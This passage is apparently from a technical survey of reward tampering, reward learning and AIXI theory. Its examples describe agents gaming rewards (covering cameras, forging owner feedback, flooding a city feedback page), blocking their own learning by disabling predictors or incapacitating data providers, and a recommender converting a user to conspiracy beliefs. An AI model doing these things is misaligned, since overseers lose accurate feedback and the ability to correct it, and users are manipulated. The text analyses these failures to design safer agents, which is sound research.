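The cleaning robot that plans ten steps ahead could earn 9 by covering its camera and only 7.4 by cleaning. Suppose a reward predictor makes the same mistake and gives a black image a reward of 1. The owner can see the floor, and reports that the room is still half dirty. Once the predictor has learned from this, a black image earns only 0.5. If that takes $k$ steps from the moment the camera goes dark, the plan earns

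$$2 \times 0.5 + k + 0.5\,(8-k) = 5 + 0.5k,$$

so covering the camera beats cleaning only if the predictor needs five steps or more. This assumes that the robot foresees the correction. A robot that doesn't foresee it will cover the camera anyway, but will have to do something useful, or find another trick, once the correction arrives. Everitt and Hutter accept that this defence is imperfect, since it depends on how quickly the predictor adapts and how easily the agent can keep inventing new tricks.

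Language model training has a parallel. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain local conditions, a model trained to maximise a learned reward also produces the responses that expose the reward model's weaknesses. Those responses are useful examples for improving the reward model.

All this depends on the owner's data reaching the predictor. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a city's AI system manages the water, traffic and public funding, and learns what residents want from a web page where they submit feedback. While experimenting with the page, the system discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It is soon approving all its own actions, and the residents' real preferences hardly count any more. People cannot correct this through the data, because the system now controls it.

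### Direct and indirect incentives

The city's system has a direct incentive to corrupt its data because false data raise the reward it predicts for its plans. Everitt and Hutter define a direct incentive by comparing two policies that produce different data but lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the environment and the true reward function. An agent has a direct incentive if it values the two policies differently. Any other reason for preferring a policy that corrupts data is an indirect incentive.

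A well-trained predictor may at first give low reward to forging data, but if the agent keeps forging, the predictor may eventually learn to give it high reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.75 per step, while forging earns 0 for $n$ steps and 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, forging is worthwhile if $0.99^n > 0.75$, which holds for $n$ up to 28. A predictor that learns more slowly would deter the agent, but would also take longer to detect a covered camera. A more short-sighted agent, with $\gamma = 0.9$, would forge only if forging went unrewarded for at most two steps, but it would be worse at any task that needs long-term planning.

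An indirect incentive can arise without scheming. For example, the robot's shortest route to its charging station might pass the terminal where its owner enters ratings, and its bumper might always hit the key that gives this route full marks. The robot first takes the route because it is short. It then infers from the false rating that the route earns a reward of 1, so it takes the route again and enters another false rating. Everitt and Hutter show that this kind of self-reinforcing loop can trap even an agent with no direct incentive.

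Decoupled feedback helps here because it lets the predictor check a rating against data from other situations. If the data already include a rating of 0 for the route, the robot may never try it. If they also include high ratings for the robot's alternatives, it may stop after one accident. However, Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always imagine an action that overwrites enough of the earlier data to start the loop.

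### Four ways to score a plan

The direct incentive depends on how the agent uses the predictor when it plans. Everitt and Hutter consider agents that use simulation optimisation, which means they score predicted futures instead of adding up reward signals. They do this because an agent that maximised the reward signal would take control of it. A predicted future can include the data that people will provide. Let $d_{<t}$ be the data so far, $d_{t:k}$ the predicted data, and $x$ the full sequence of actions and observations.

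The **stationary** reward function ignores the predicted data, while the **dynamic** one includes them:

$$R^{\text{stat}}_t = \mathrm{RP}_t(x \mid d_{<t}), \qquad R^{\text{dyn}}_t = \mathrm{RP}_t(x \mid d_{<t}\,d_{t:k}).$$

The **counterfactual** reward function uses the data $\tilde d$ that the agent would have received if it had followed a fixed default policy from the start:

$$R^{\text{count}}_t = \sum_{\tilde d} P\big(\tilde d \mid do(\pi_{\text{default}})\big)\,\mathrm{RP}_t(x \mid \tilde d),$$

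where $P$ takes into account everything the agent has learned about its environment. Finally, an **integrated Bayesian** predictor is not a separate module. It averages over the possible true reward functions $R$, using the agent's own beliefs $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{RP}^{\xi}(x \mid d) = \sum_{R} \xi(R \mid x, d)\,R(x).$$

The agent uses this predictor with a dynamic reward function.

The designs behave differently in a small example. A workshop robot can make one product, A or B. Its owner's true reward function is either $R_A$ or $R_B$, with equal probability. Making A gives a reward of 0.5 under $R_A$, making B gives 1 under $R_B$, and anything else gives 0. Before it starts, the robot can either ask the owner which product to make, and get a truthful answer, or forge the answer "B". A naive predictor treats any answer as true, even one the robot forged.

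| Design | Value of asking | Value of forging "B" | What the robot does | True reward on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, unaware | 0.5 | 0.5 | Makes B, with no reason to ask or forge | 0.5 |
| Stationary, aware | 0.375 | 0.5 | Prevents itself from learning, then makes B | 0.5 |
| Dynamic, naive predictor | 0.75 | **1** | Forges "B", then makes B | 0.5 |
| Dynamic, integrated Bayesian | **0.75** | 0.5 | Asks, then makes what the owner wants | 0.75 |
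| Counterfactual, default is to ask | **0.75** | 0.5 | Asks, then makes what the owner wants | 0.75 |

The naive dynamic agent expects an honest answer to be "A" half the time, for a reward of 0.5, and "B" the other half, for a reward of 1, which averages 0.75. Forging the answer "B" guarantees a reward of 1, so the agent forges it, even though B is worth nothing to the owner half the time.

The counterfactual agent may use the same naive predictor, but it feeds the predictor the answer that the owner would have given if asked. A forged "B" gives no information about that answer, so the agent would still be undecided between $R_A$ and $R_B$, and making B would be worth 0.5. The agent asks the owner because asking reveals the answer.

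### Plans that change as data arrive

The stationary agent scores both products using its present data, under which $R_A$ and $R_B$ are equally likely. This makes A worth 0.25 and B worth 0.5. The calculation doesn't use future answers, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them. Everitt and Hutter prove that a stationary agent has no direct incentive to corrupt data, provided it is self-corruption unaware, meaning it plans as if it will always follow its present policy.

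The drawback of learning the reward function during operation is time inconsistency. Each new piece of data changes the function the agent maximises, so it may abandon a plan halfway through. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter compare the worst case to a person who keeps making dental appointments but always cancels at the last moment, and so never sees a dentist.

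An agent that is aware of these changes will try to prevent them. In the workshop, it predicts that the answer "A" would make it produce A, which it now values at 0.25, and that "B" would make it produce B, which it values at 0.5. It therefore values learning at 0.375 on average and blocking the answer at 0.5. Everitt and Hutter call this incentive worrying because the agent could prevent learning by disabling the predictor or incapacitating the people who provide the data. They conclude that designers should never combine a stationary reward function with self-corruption awareness.

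Unawareness also has drawbacks. The agent does not defend its reward function, and it has no reason to find out what its owner wants. If the owner volunteers the answer, the workshop robot will act on it and earn 0.75 on average, but it will not make an effort to ask. It also does not use corrections that it can foresee. Suppose an agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward predictor has not yet learned this. A stationary agent steals until somebody notices and provides new data, while a dynamic agent might never start, because it expects the correction.

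Other researchers have looked for ways to change a reward function without giving the agent a reason to interfere. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) includes a method for a seamless transition between two reward functions, in which the agent acts as if it did not anticipate the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from an ordinary goal and constructs a version that accepts updates. Under the paper's assumptions, the new goal has an optimal policy that would also be optimal for the original goal if updates sent through the designated channels were sure to leave that goal unchanged. The agent then has no reason to resist an update, but it still depends on somebody to send the right one.

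### Why a Bayesian agent gains nothing by forging

The integrated Bayesian agent does plan for future data, and still doesn't forge them. The proof uses the law of total expectation. Let $x$ be the product the robot makes, $d$ the answer it receives and $\pi$ its policy. The value of the policy is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x,d} P(x,d \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid x,d,\pi)\,R(x).$$

The product of the two probabilities is the joint probability of $x$, $d$ and $R$. Nothing else in the sum depends on $d$, so adding up over all possible answers removes it:

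$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x,R} P(x,R \mid \pi)\,R(x) = \sum_{R} P(R)\sum_x P(x \mid R,\pi)\,R(x).$$

The last step holds because the owner's true reward function was fixed before the robot acted, so the robot's choice of policy is no evidence about it.

The formula no longer contains the data, which can now affect the value only through $P(x \mid R,\pi)$, which describes how well the product fits the true reward function. A robot that forges the answer "B" makes B under either reward function, for a value of $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, the same as if it had made B without any answer. A robot that asks makes A under $R_A$ and B under $R_B$, for a value of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. The proof does not apply to the naive predictor because it replaces $P(R \mid x,d,\pi)$ with a belief that ignores who wrote the answer.

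Everitt and Hutter admit that their theorem makes a somewhat contrived comparison, between policies that lead to the same behaviour for each true reward function but produce different data. In practice, better data let an agent fit its behaviour to what its owner wants. This helps the design, because honest data are usually, though not always, more informative than corrupt data.

This approach can fail if the agent has a wrong model of how data relate to the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues, who call the approach direct learning, explain that the agent cannot learn this relation from experience because it never observes the true reward, so the designers have to supply it. Suppose the designers tell the workshop robot that every answer is reliable, including one it writes itself. The robot then expects a forged answer to be right, so it values forging and asking equally, at 0.75.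 If forging is slightly quicker, it forges, and its average true reward is 0.5. This is the same result as for the naive agent, although the robot isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the designers instead tell the robot that its owner's answers are noise, it will ignore them and make B.

A Bayesian agent also has an incentive to gather information, and this incentive may be too strong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. The design also requires full Bayesian reasoning, which is often computationally intractable, and engineers usually prefer to build a system from separate components.

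### Testing plans for corruption

If the predictor has to be a separate component, the agent can use its own, better model of the world to check for corruption. In the test Everitt and Hutter describe, the agent compares the predictor's current belief in each reward function with the belief it expects the predictor to have after the agent follows a plan. The agent may choose the plan only if the two are equal for every reward function.

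In the workshop, the predictor now assigns $R_B$ a probability of 0.5. After an honest question, that probability is equally likely to become 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, so the agent is allowed to ask. It is not allowed to forge, because the probability would certainly become 1 after a forgery. The naive dynamic agent then chooses to ask, which is what its owner would want.

The test checks only the average belief, so a forgery that preserves this average can pass. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to forge "A" or "B", the expected belief in $R_B$ is still 0.5. The naive predictor assigns this plan a value of 0.75, the same as asking, but its true value is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.375$. Everitt and Hutter's theorem about the test uses a stricter condition, which requires the beliefs to match for each sequence of actions and observations. This condition excludes the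 coin-toss forgery. It also seems to exclude acting on an honest answer, since a robot that goes on to make A must have received the answer "A", after which the predictor is no longer undecided.

Sometimes no plan passes even the looser test. Suppose the robot has seen the owner's order book and knows that the answer will be "B". An honest question would then move the predictor's belief from 0.5 to 1, just as a forgery would, so both fail the test. If the owner is going to announce the answer anyway, every plan fails unless it prevents the announcement, which the test should not encourage. A possible repair is to compare the expected belief with the one expected under a default policy instead of with the present belief, so that asking passes if it is the default.

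An earlier version of the test comes from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$ over states of the world. The paper proves that, without a further constraint, every action has the same value as it would for an ordinary reward-maximiser. For example, suppose a chess-playing agent thinks losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while a neutral position is worth 0 in either case. It can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to show 1. Only the utility function that values losing at 1 fits that reward, so the agent becomes certain of it and values the plan at 1.

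The constraint uses two predictions of the reward in a state $s$. The first, $B(r \mid s)$, is the agent's forecast of the reward it will observe. The second, $C(r \mid s)$, is the forecast implied by its beliefs about the utility function, assuming an honest sensor. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state the action might lead to. After a loss with an altered sensor, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the agent may not take that action. For permitted actions, the expected belief in each utility function equals the present one:

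$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(u, r \mid s) = C(u).$$

The first step replaces $B$ with $C$, which the constraint allows, and the second adds up over all possible rewards.

The value of an action then becomes $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which doesn't contain the reward. Losing is worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The method's main attraction is that designers do not have to list the actions that count as wireheading. The accompanying experiment was very small, with 20 states that each paired one of five ordinary situations with one of four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were ten possible utility functions, and the agent could go straight to any state. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent based its beliefs about utility on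 two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was honest. Under most settings, the constraint left it only states with an honest sensor to choose from.

The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that at least one action is permitted. This assumption may fail in a real machine. The forecasts must agree in every state that has a positive probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a sensor fault is enough to rule out an action, and every action may carry such a chance. The paper leaves open whether approximate agreement, or agreement on average, would be enough. The constraint also permits a sensor stuck at 0 in a neutral position, where the honest reward is certain to be 0. The agent has no reason to break its sensor in this way, but the constraint doesn't prevent it from doing so by accident.

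### Learning processes that an agent can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that the coin-tossing robot example does not separate. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

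Their example is a chess player that plays white if a coin comes up heads and black if it comes up tails, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

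A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that lowers its score under every reward function it might learn. Suppose a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whichever goal a parent names. Banking pays 10 under the banker's goal, and medicine pays 1 under the doctor's. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother costs 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1, although asking the father would have allowed a higher score under both goals (10 instead of 9 for the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 for the doctor's). Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can happen with any riggable process if its reward functions are suitably relabeled, and that it never happens with an unriggable one.

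They trained agents on a small grid version of this example with Q-learning, running each setup 1,000 times. Every move cost 0.1. The father stood closer than the mother, but they counted the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, and gave each goal a probability of one half if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent adopted the goal the mother would have named if it had gone straight to her.

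| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Value by its own estimate | True reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
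| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks over to hear an answer it can predict, because the reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids a question because it can predict the answer. In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the agent picks the wrong parent because he is nearer. The standard agent does as well as the counterfactual one only in the last row, where the process is uninfluenceable.

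Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because in the third row the equivalent process has the agent learn odd mixtures, such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that function itself. If its goal is instead the function that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing one itself gives it no information about that function.

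What the agent learns then depends on the default policy. If the workshop robot's default were to make B without asking, the counterfactual data would contain no answer, and the robot would keep making B even after its owner had told it to make A. The agent also can't use the answer to a new question unless the default policy would have led to the same information. Everitt and Hutter suggest a knowledge-seeking or random policy as the default, since these are more likely to encounter varied data. The agent must also simulate a second history alongside the real one, in principle at every step.

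The method requires the designers to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the agent learns by one of the uninfluenceable methods but plans as if nobody will change that method. The agent then has no reason to resist if its users replace it.

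### When the true reward function changes

All of these designs assume that the owner has one true reward function, which the agent cannot alter. The last step of the Bayesian proof depends on this assumption. If a policy can change what the owner wants, $P(R \mid \pi)$ is no longer equal to $P(R)$, and an agent can gain by making its owner easier to please. Tests for forged data would not catch this, because the owner's answers would be honest. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which measures how well an assistant can learn a person's preferences while helping them, avoids the problem by fixing the sequence of preferences before the interaction begins.

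In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person's reward function is fixed. In their main example, a recommender system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob assigns a reward of −100 to the first exposure but, once he is a believer, 100 to each later one. A system that maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

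A stationary reward function scores everything by Bob's initial preferences, which prevents this if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob, as a believer, would ask the system to keep doing the same thing. Scoring by initial preferences can even give the system an incentive to change them. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

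They also consider using the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which resembles a counterfactual reward function whose default policy is to do nothing. This avoids locking in the person's initial preferences, but the system would not help people develop better preferences than they would have developed on their own, and it would still make Derek a poet. A stricter rule allows only policies that leave the development of a person's preferences unchanged. Like the corruption test, this rule limits the plans the system may consider. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing.

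Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals permits influence only when the result scores higher than inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. For Bob, inaction is again the only option, since the sceptic and the believer disagree about every conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of optimal behaviour will settle such cases, but they are somewhat encouraged that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

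## Wrong models of the environment

Simulation optimisation, utility functions defined over a model and the Bayesian reward predictor all require the agent to predict the effects of its actions. An agent may predict wrongly, for instance because its environment class leaves out the true environment. This differs from wireheading, in which the agent may predict its false reward correctly. A cleaning robot with a worse model might never work out that covering its camera would increase its reward. A better model therefore corrects wrong predictions but can make wireheading easier.

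### The prediction bound

Realisability gives a Bayesian agent a strong guarantee about its predictions. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, with prior weight $w_\mu$. The mixture $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $w_\mu\,\mu$. So for every sequence of actions and percepts,

$$\xi(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}).$$

In technical terms, the mixture dominates the true environment. If the true environment has weight $w_\mu = 2^{-10}$, the agent assigns a probability of at least 1/2048 to a sequence whose true probability is 1/2.

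A bound on the agent's errors follows in three steps. First, by the inequality above, $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ is never more than $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Next, the expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term per time step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities for the next percept and the agent's. Finally, each divergence is at least as large as the squared error of that prediction. Together:

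$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e}\big(\mu(e \mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

For a weight of $2^{-10}$, the right-hand side is $10\ln 2$, or about 6.9, however long the agent runs. Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent splits its belief equally between the percept that will arrive and another. Its squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, so it can be this unsure at most 13 times. Each extra bit in the description of the world adds only 0.69 to the right-hand side.

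The bound applies to predictions of the percepts the agent receives, even if those percepts are inaccurate. If the model class contains a world where the shower short-circuits the reward sensor, the agent will soon predict the false reward well. The bound does not apply to the true reward, which can differ between worlds that produce identical percepts, as in the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards.

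It also does not cover actions the agent never tries, because the expectation is over the histories that the agent's own actions produce. Suppose two hypotheses agree about what is behind the left door and disagree about the right one. An agent that always takes the left door will see nothing that changes their relative weight. The agent may have zero prediction error and still be completely wrong about the right door. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for other actions generally do not.

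### Priors that expect disaster

Leike and Hutter used this gap to show how badly AIXI can behave. They take any computable policy $\pi$, such as one that makes a cleaning robot drive in circles, and construct a prior that keeps AIXI on it. Starting from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

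$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a universal prior. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they are about 0.99 and 0.01. Leaving the circle earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 per step under $\xi$, so leaving is worth at most 0.0099. Driving in circles has the same value under both. If that value is 0.05, the robot keeps circling, even if vacuuming would really earn 0.6. It will leave only if it comes to expect almost nothing from circling. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

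Experience does not correct this prior, even though hell does not exist, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability while the robot obeys. The odds therefore stay at 100 to 1 however long it circles. A single disobedient action followed by any positive reward would refute $\nu$, but the robot expects to lose nearly all future reward if it tries one.

A trainer could try to free the robot by withholding reward for circling until the robot expected little reward from it. This could be difficult if $\varepsilon$ is very small, because an occasional accidental reward might keep the robot's expected reward above the threshold. The trainer could also temporarily take over the controls and force the robot to try other actions. That would show the robot that this hell does not exist, but another prior could place the disaster after an action that the training did not include.

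The result undermined the claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that act differently after some history, the class contains an environment that produces that history and then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second a reward of 0.

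The claim that AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence holds only if the measure weights environments by AIXI's own prior. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the measure uses a different one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitably chosen universal prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both non-trivial and independent of the prior. The prior matters less in some narrower classes of environments. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayes-optimal agent with an ever-growing planning horizon approaches the best possible value.

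One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. The weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and a dogmatic prior corresponds to a very odd language. Leike and Hutter agree that this language is unnatural, but found it hard to say what makes a language natural. One could require a short translator between the chosen language and a standard one, but running standard programs in the dogmatic language takes only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Translating in the opposite direction takes more bits because the translator has to describe $\pi$. Someone must also still choose the standard language. The theorem therefore shows that a universal prior need not be a good one, but it gives no reason to think that a prior based on an everyday programming language would be dogmatic.

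To use the theorem themselves, with a prior that expects disaster after any tampering, designers would have to describe every kind of tampering, just as they would for a penalty in a reward function.

The more direct remedy is to explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds periods of exploration, and in every computable environment the average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whatever the prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because the agent must take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, since no policy could then do better. An agent that explored this thoroughly would presumably also try any delusion box within reach.

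### Manipulation from inside the hypotheses

A dogmatic prior gives a large weight to a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until a certain moment. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the ordinary universal prior may contain such hypotheses even if nobody picked an odd language. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make some conspicuous part of their universe display the percepts that one of these agents receives. A program that simulates their universe and reads off the display would predict the agent's percepts correctly until the beings displayed something false to influence a decision.

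The argument depends on program length. The true hypothesis must specify the laws of our universe and where in it the agent's sensors are, which could take many bits. The beings can choose a place for their output that is easy to describe. If this made their program four bits shorter, it would have 16 times the weight of the true one. An agent that considered only these two hypotheses would give the beings' program a probability of 94%, and no evidence would change that as long as both made the same predictions. Exploration would not help either, because the beings could display correct percepts for every action the agent tried.

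The prediction bound limits how often this can happen. But it weights all errors equally, and one false prediction about an irreversible action may be enough to cause lasting harm.

One main reply is that the beings do not know which agent they are imitating and must guess among a vast number of possible ones. Specifying the right one may take as many bits as locating the sensors in the true hypothesis. This comparison of lengths is informal, and either hypothesis could turn out to be shorter. The other main reply is that the argument assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent has to simulate a whole civilisation to get a single prediction. A prior that also penalised long running times would give such a program very little weight. The argument is a bigger problem for the universal prior as an ideal of reasoning than for any system that runs on a real computer.

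### When no hypothesis is true

Without realisability, when the true environment is not among its hypotheses, a Bayesian agent can become confident of something false even if it explores. Suppose a dispenser gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it gives the reward 20% or 70% of the time. Each reward multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and each visit without one multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, so a reward and a failure together multiply them by about 1.31. If the agent starts with equal odds and receives 50 rewards in 100 visits, it ends with odds of about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 70%. If a second dispenser always gives 0.6, the agent ignores it because it expects an average of 0.7 from the first, which actually gives 0.5.

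*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives a version of the prediction bound that also covers this case. For any true environment $\mu$, the total expected squared error over $n$ steps is at most

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\Big(D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)+\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}\Big),$$

where $D_{1:n}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those of hypothesis $\rho$ over all $n$ steps. If $\mu$ is in the class, choosing $\rho=\mu$ makes the divergence zero and gives back the earlier bound. If some false hypothesis is so close to the truth that the divergence never exceeds a fixed limit, the agent's predictions still converge. In the dispenser example, the divergence of the better hypothesis grows by 0.087 with each visit. The bound therefore rises without limit, and so does the actual error, by about 0.08 per visit.

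AIXI's class is enormous, but it contains only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. A world that contains AIXI, perhaps as another player in a game, can therefore lie outside the class. Adding such worlds does not necessarily solve the problem, because the Bayes-optimal agent for the larger class is a new agent, and worlds that contain it may be missing from that class. The problem is worse for smaller agents. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world is far more complex than any agent within it, so a class that included an exact description of it would be intractably large.

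### Joint AIXI

AIXI does not try to predict its own actions. The most direct way to put the agent into its own model is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence that one unknown program produces. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses a universal distribution $\xi_U$ over whole histories, and predicts the result of an action by conditioning on having taken it:

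$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$, which now depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose two hypotheses have predicted all percepts equally well, but one gave each of the last ten actions a probability of 1 and the other gave each a probability of 1/2. Those ten actions have raised the weight of the first hypothesis relative to the second by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so its prediction of the next percept now counts for that much more. Joint AIXI thus treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a form of evidential decision theory.

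Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice back as the reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment easily. If the environment has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$, the probability ordinary AIXI gives to the entire correct record of rewards never falls below $2^{-10}$. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions along which that probability falls to zero. The proof adapts an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who showed that a universal predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it.

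Rescaling the predictions largely repairs this. The universal distribution is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, and rescaling divides them by their sum at each step. The agent then learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct percept tends to 1 for any sequence of actions, as long as percepts keep arriving. Since the rescaled predictions converge to the correct percept, the original predictions in the copying environment must have kept leaving some probability unassigned rather than favouring the wrong reward. An agent that treats missing probability as death would keep expecting that it might die. It is an open problem whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance, such as a dispenser that pays out 75% of the time, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

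In the negative theorem, an adversary can choose the actions, and the harmful sequence cannot be computable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 at every step, which is a computable sequence, so an agent that followed it would learn to predict its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They also mention a variant that judges each hypothesis only by how well it predicts percepts. This variant's mixture dominates AIXI's, so it has the usual kind of prediction bound.

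### Hypotheses that include the agent

Other researchers have tried to restore realisability by building a class that contains the agent, or to replace it with a weaker assumption.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | All agents use the same oracle to predict one another | Each agent's policy is nearly the best reply to the others, if the agents explore enough |
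| Self-AIXI with random exploration | The true environment and the agent's own policy are in its classes | A value within a small margin of the best achievable |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | The agent's class contains the true universe, including the agent | Accurate predictions, and a policy that is nearly the best by the agent's own beliefs |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Some hypothesis is true as far as it goes | Average reward close to, or above, the best worst case under that hypothesis |

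A class that contains its own predictors leads to a paradox, because a program could query which of two symbols it is more likely to print and then print the other one. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this by sometimes answering at random. Given a query about whether a program will print a certain symbol with probability above $p$, such an oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random. For the program described above and $p = 1/2$, the oracle says yes half the time, so the program prints each symbol half the time and neither answer is wrong. If a program might never finish, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible symbols.

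*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also policies that are Bayes-optimal against the class. Game theorists say that beliefs based on such a class have a "grain of truth". Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have.

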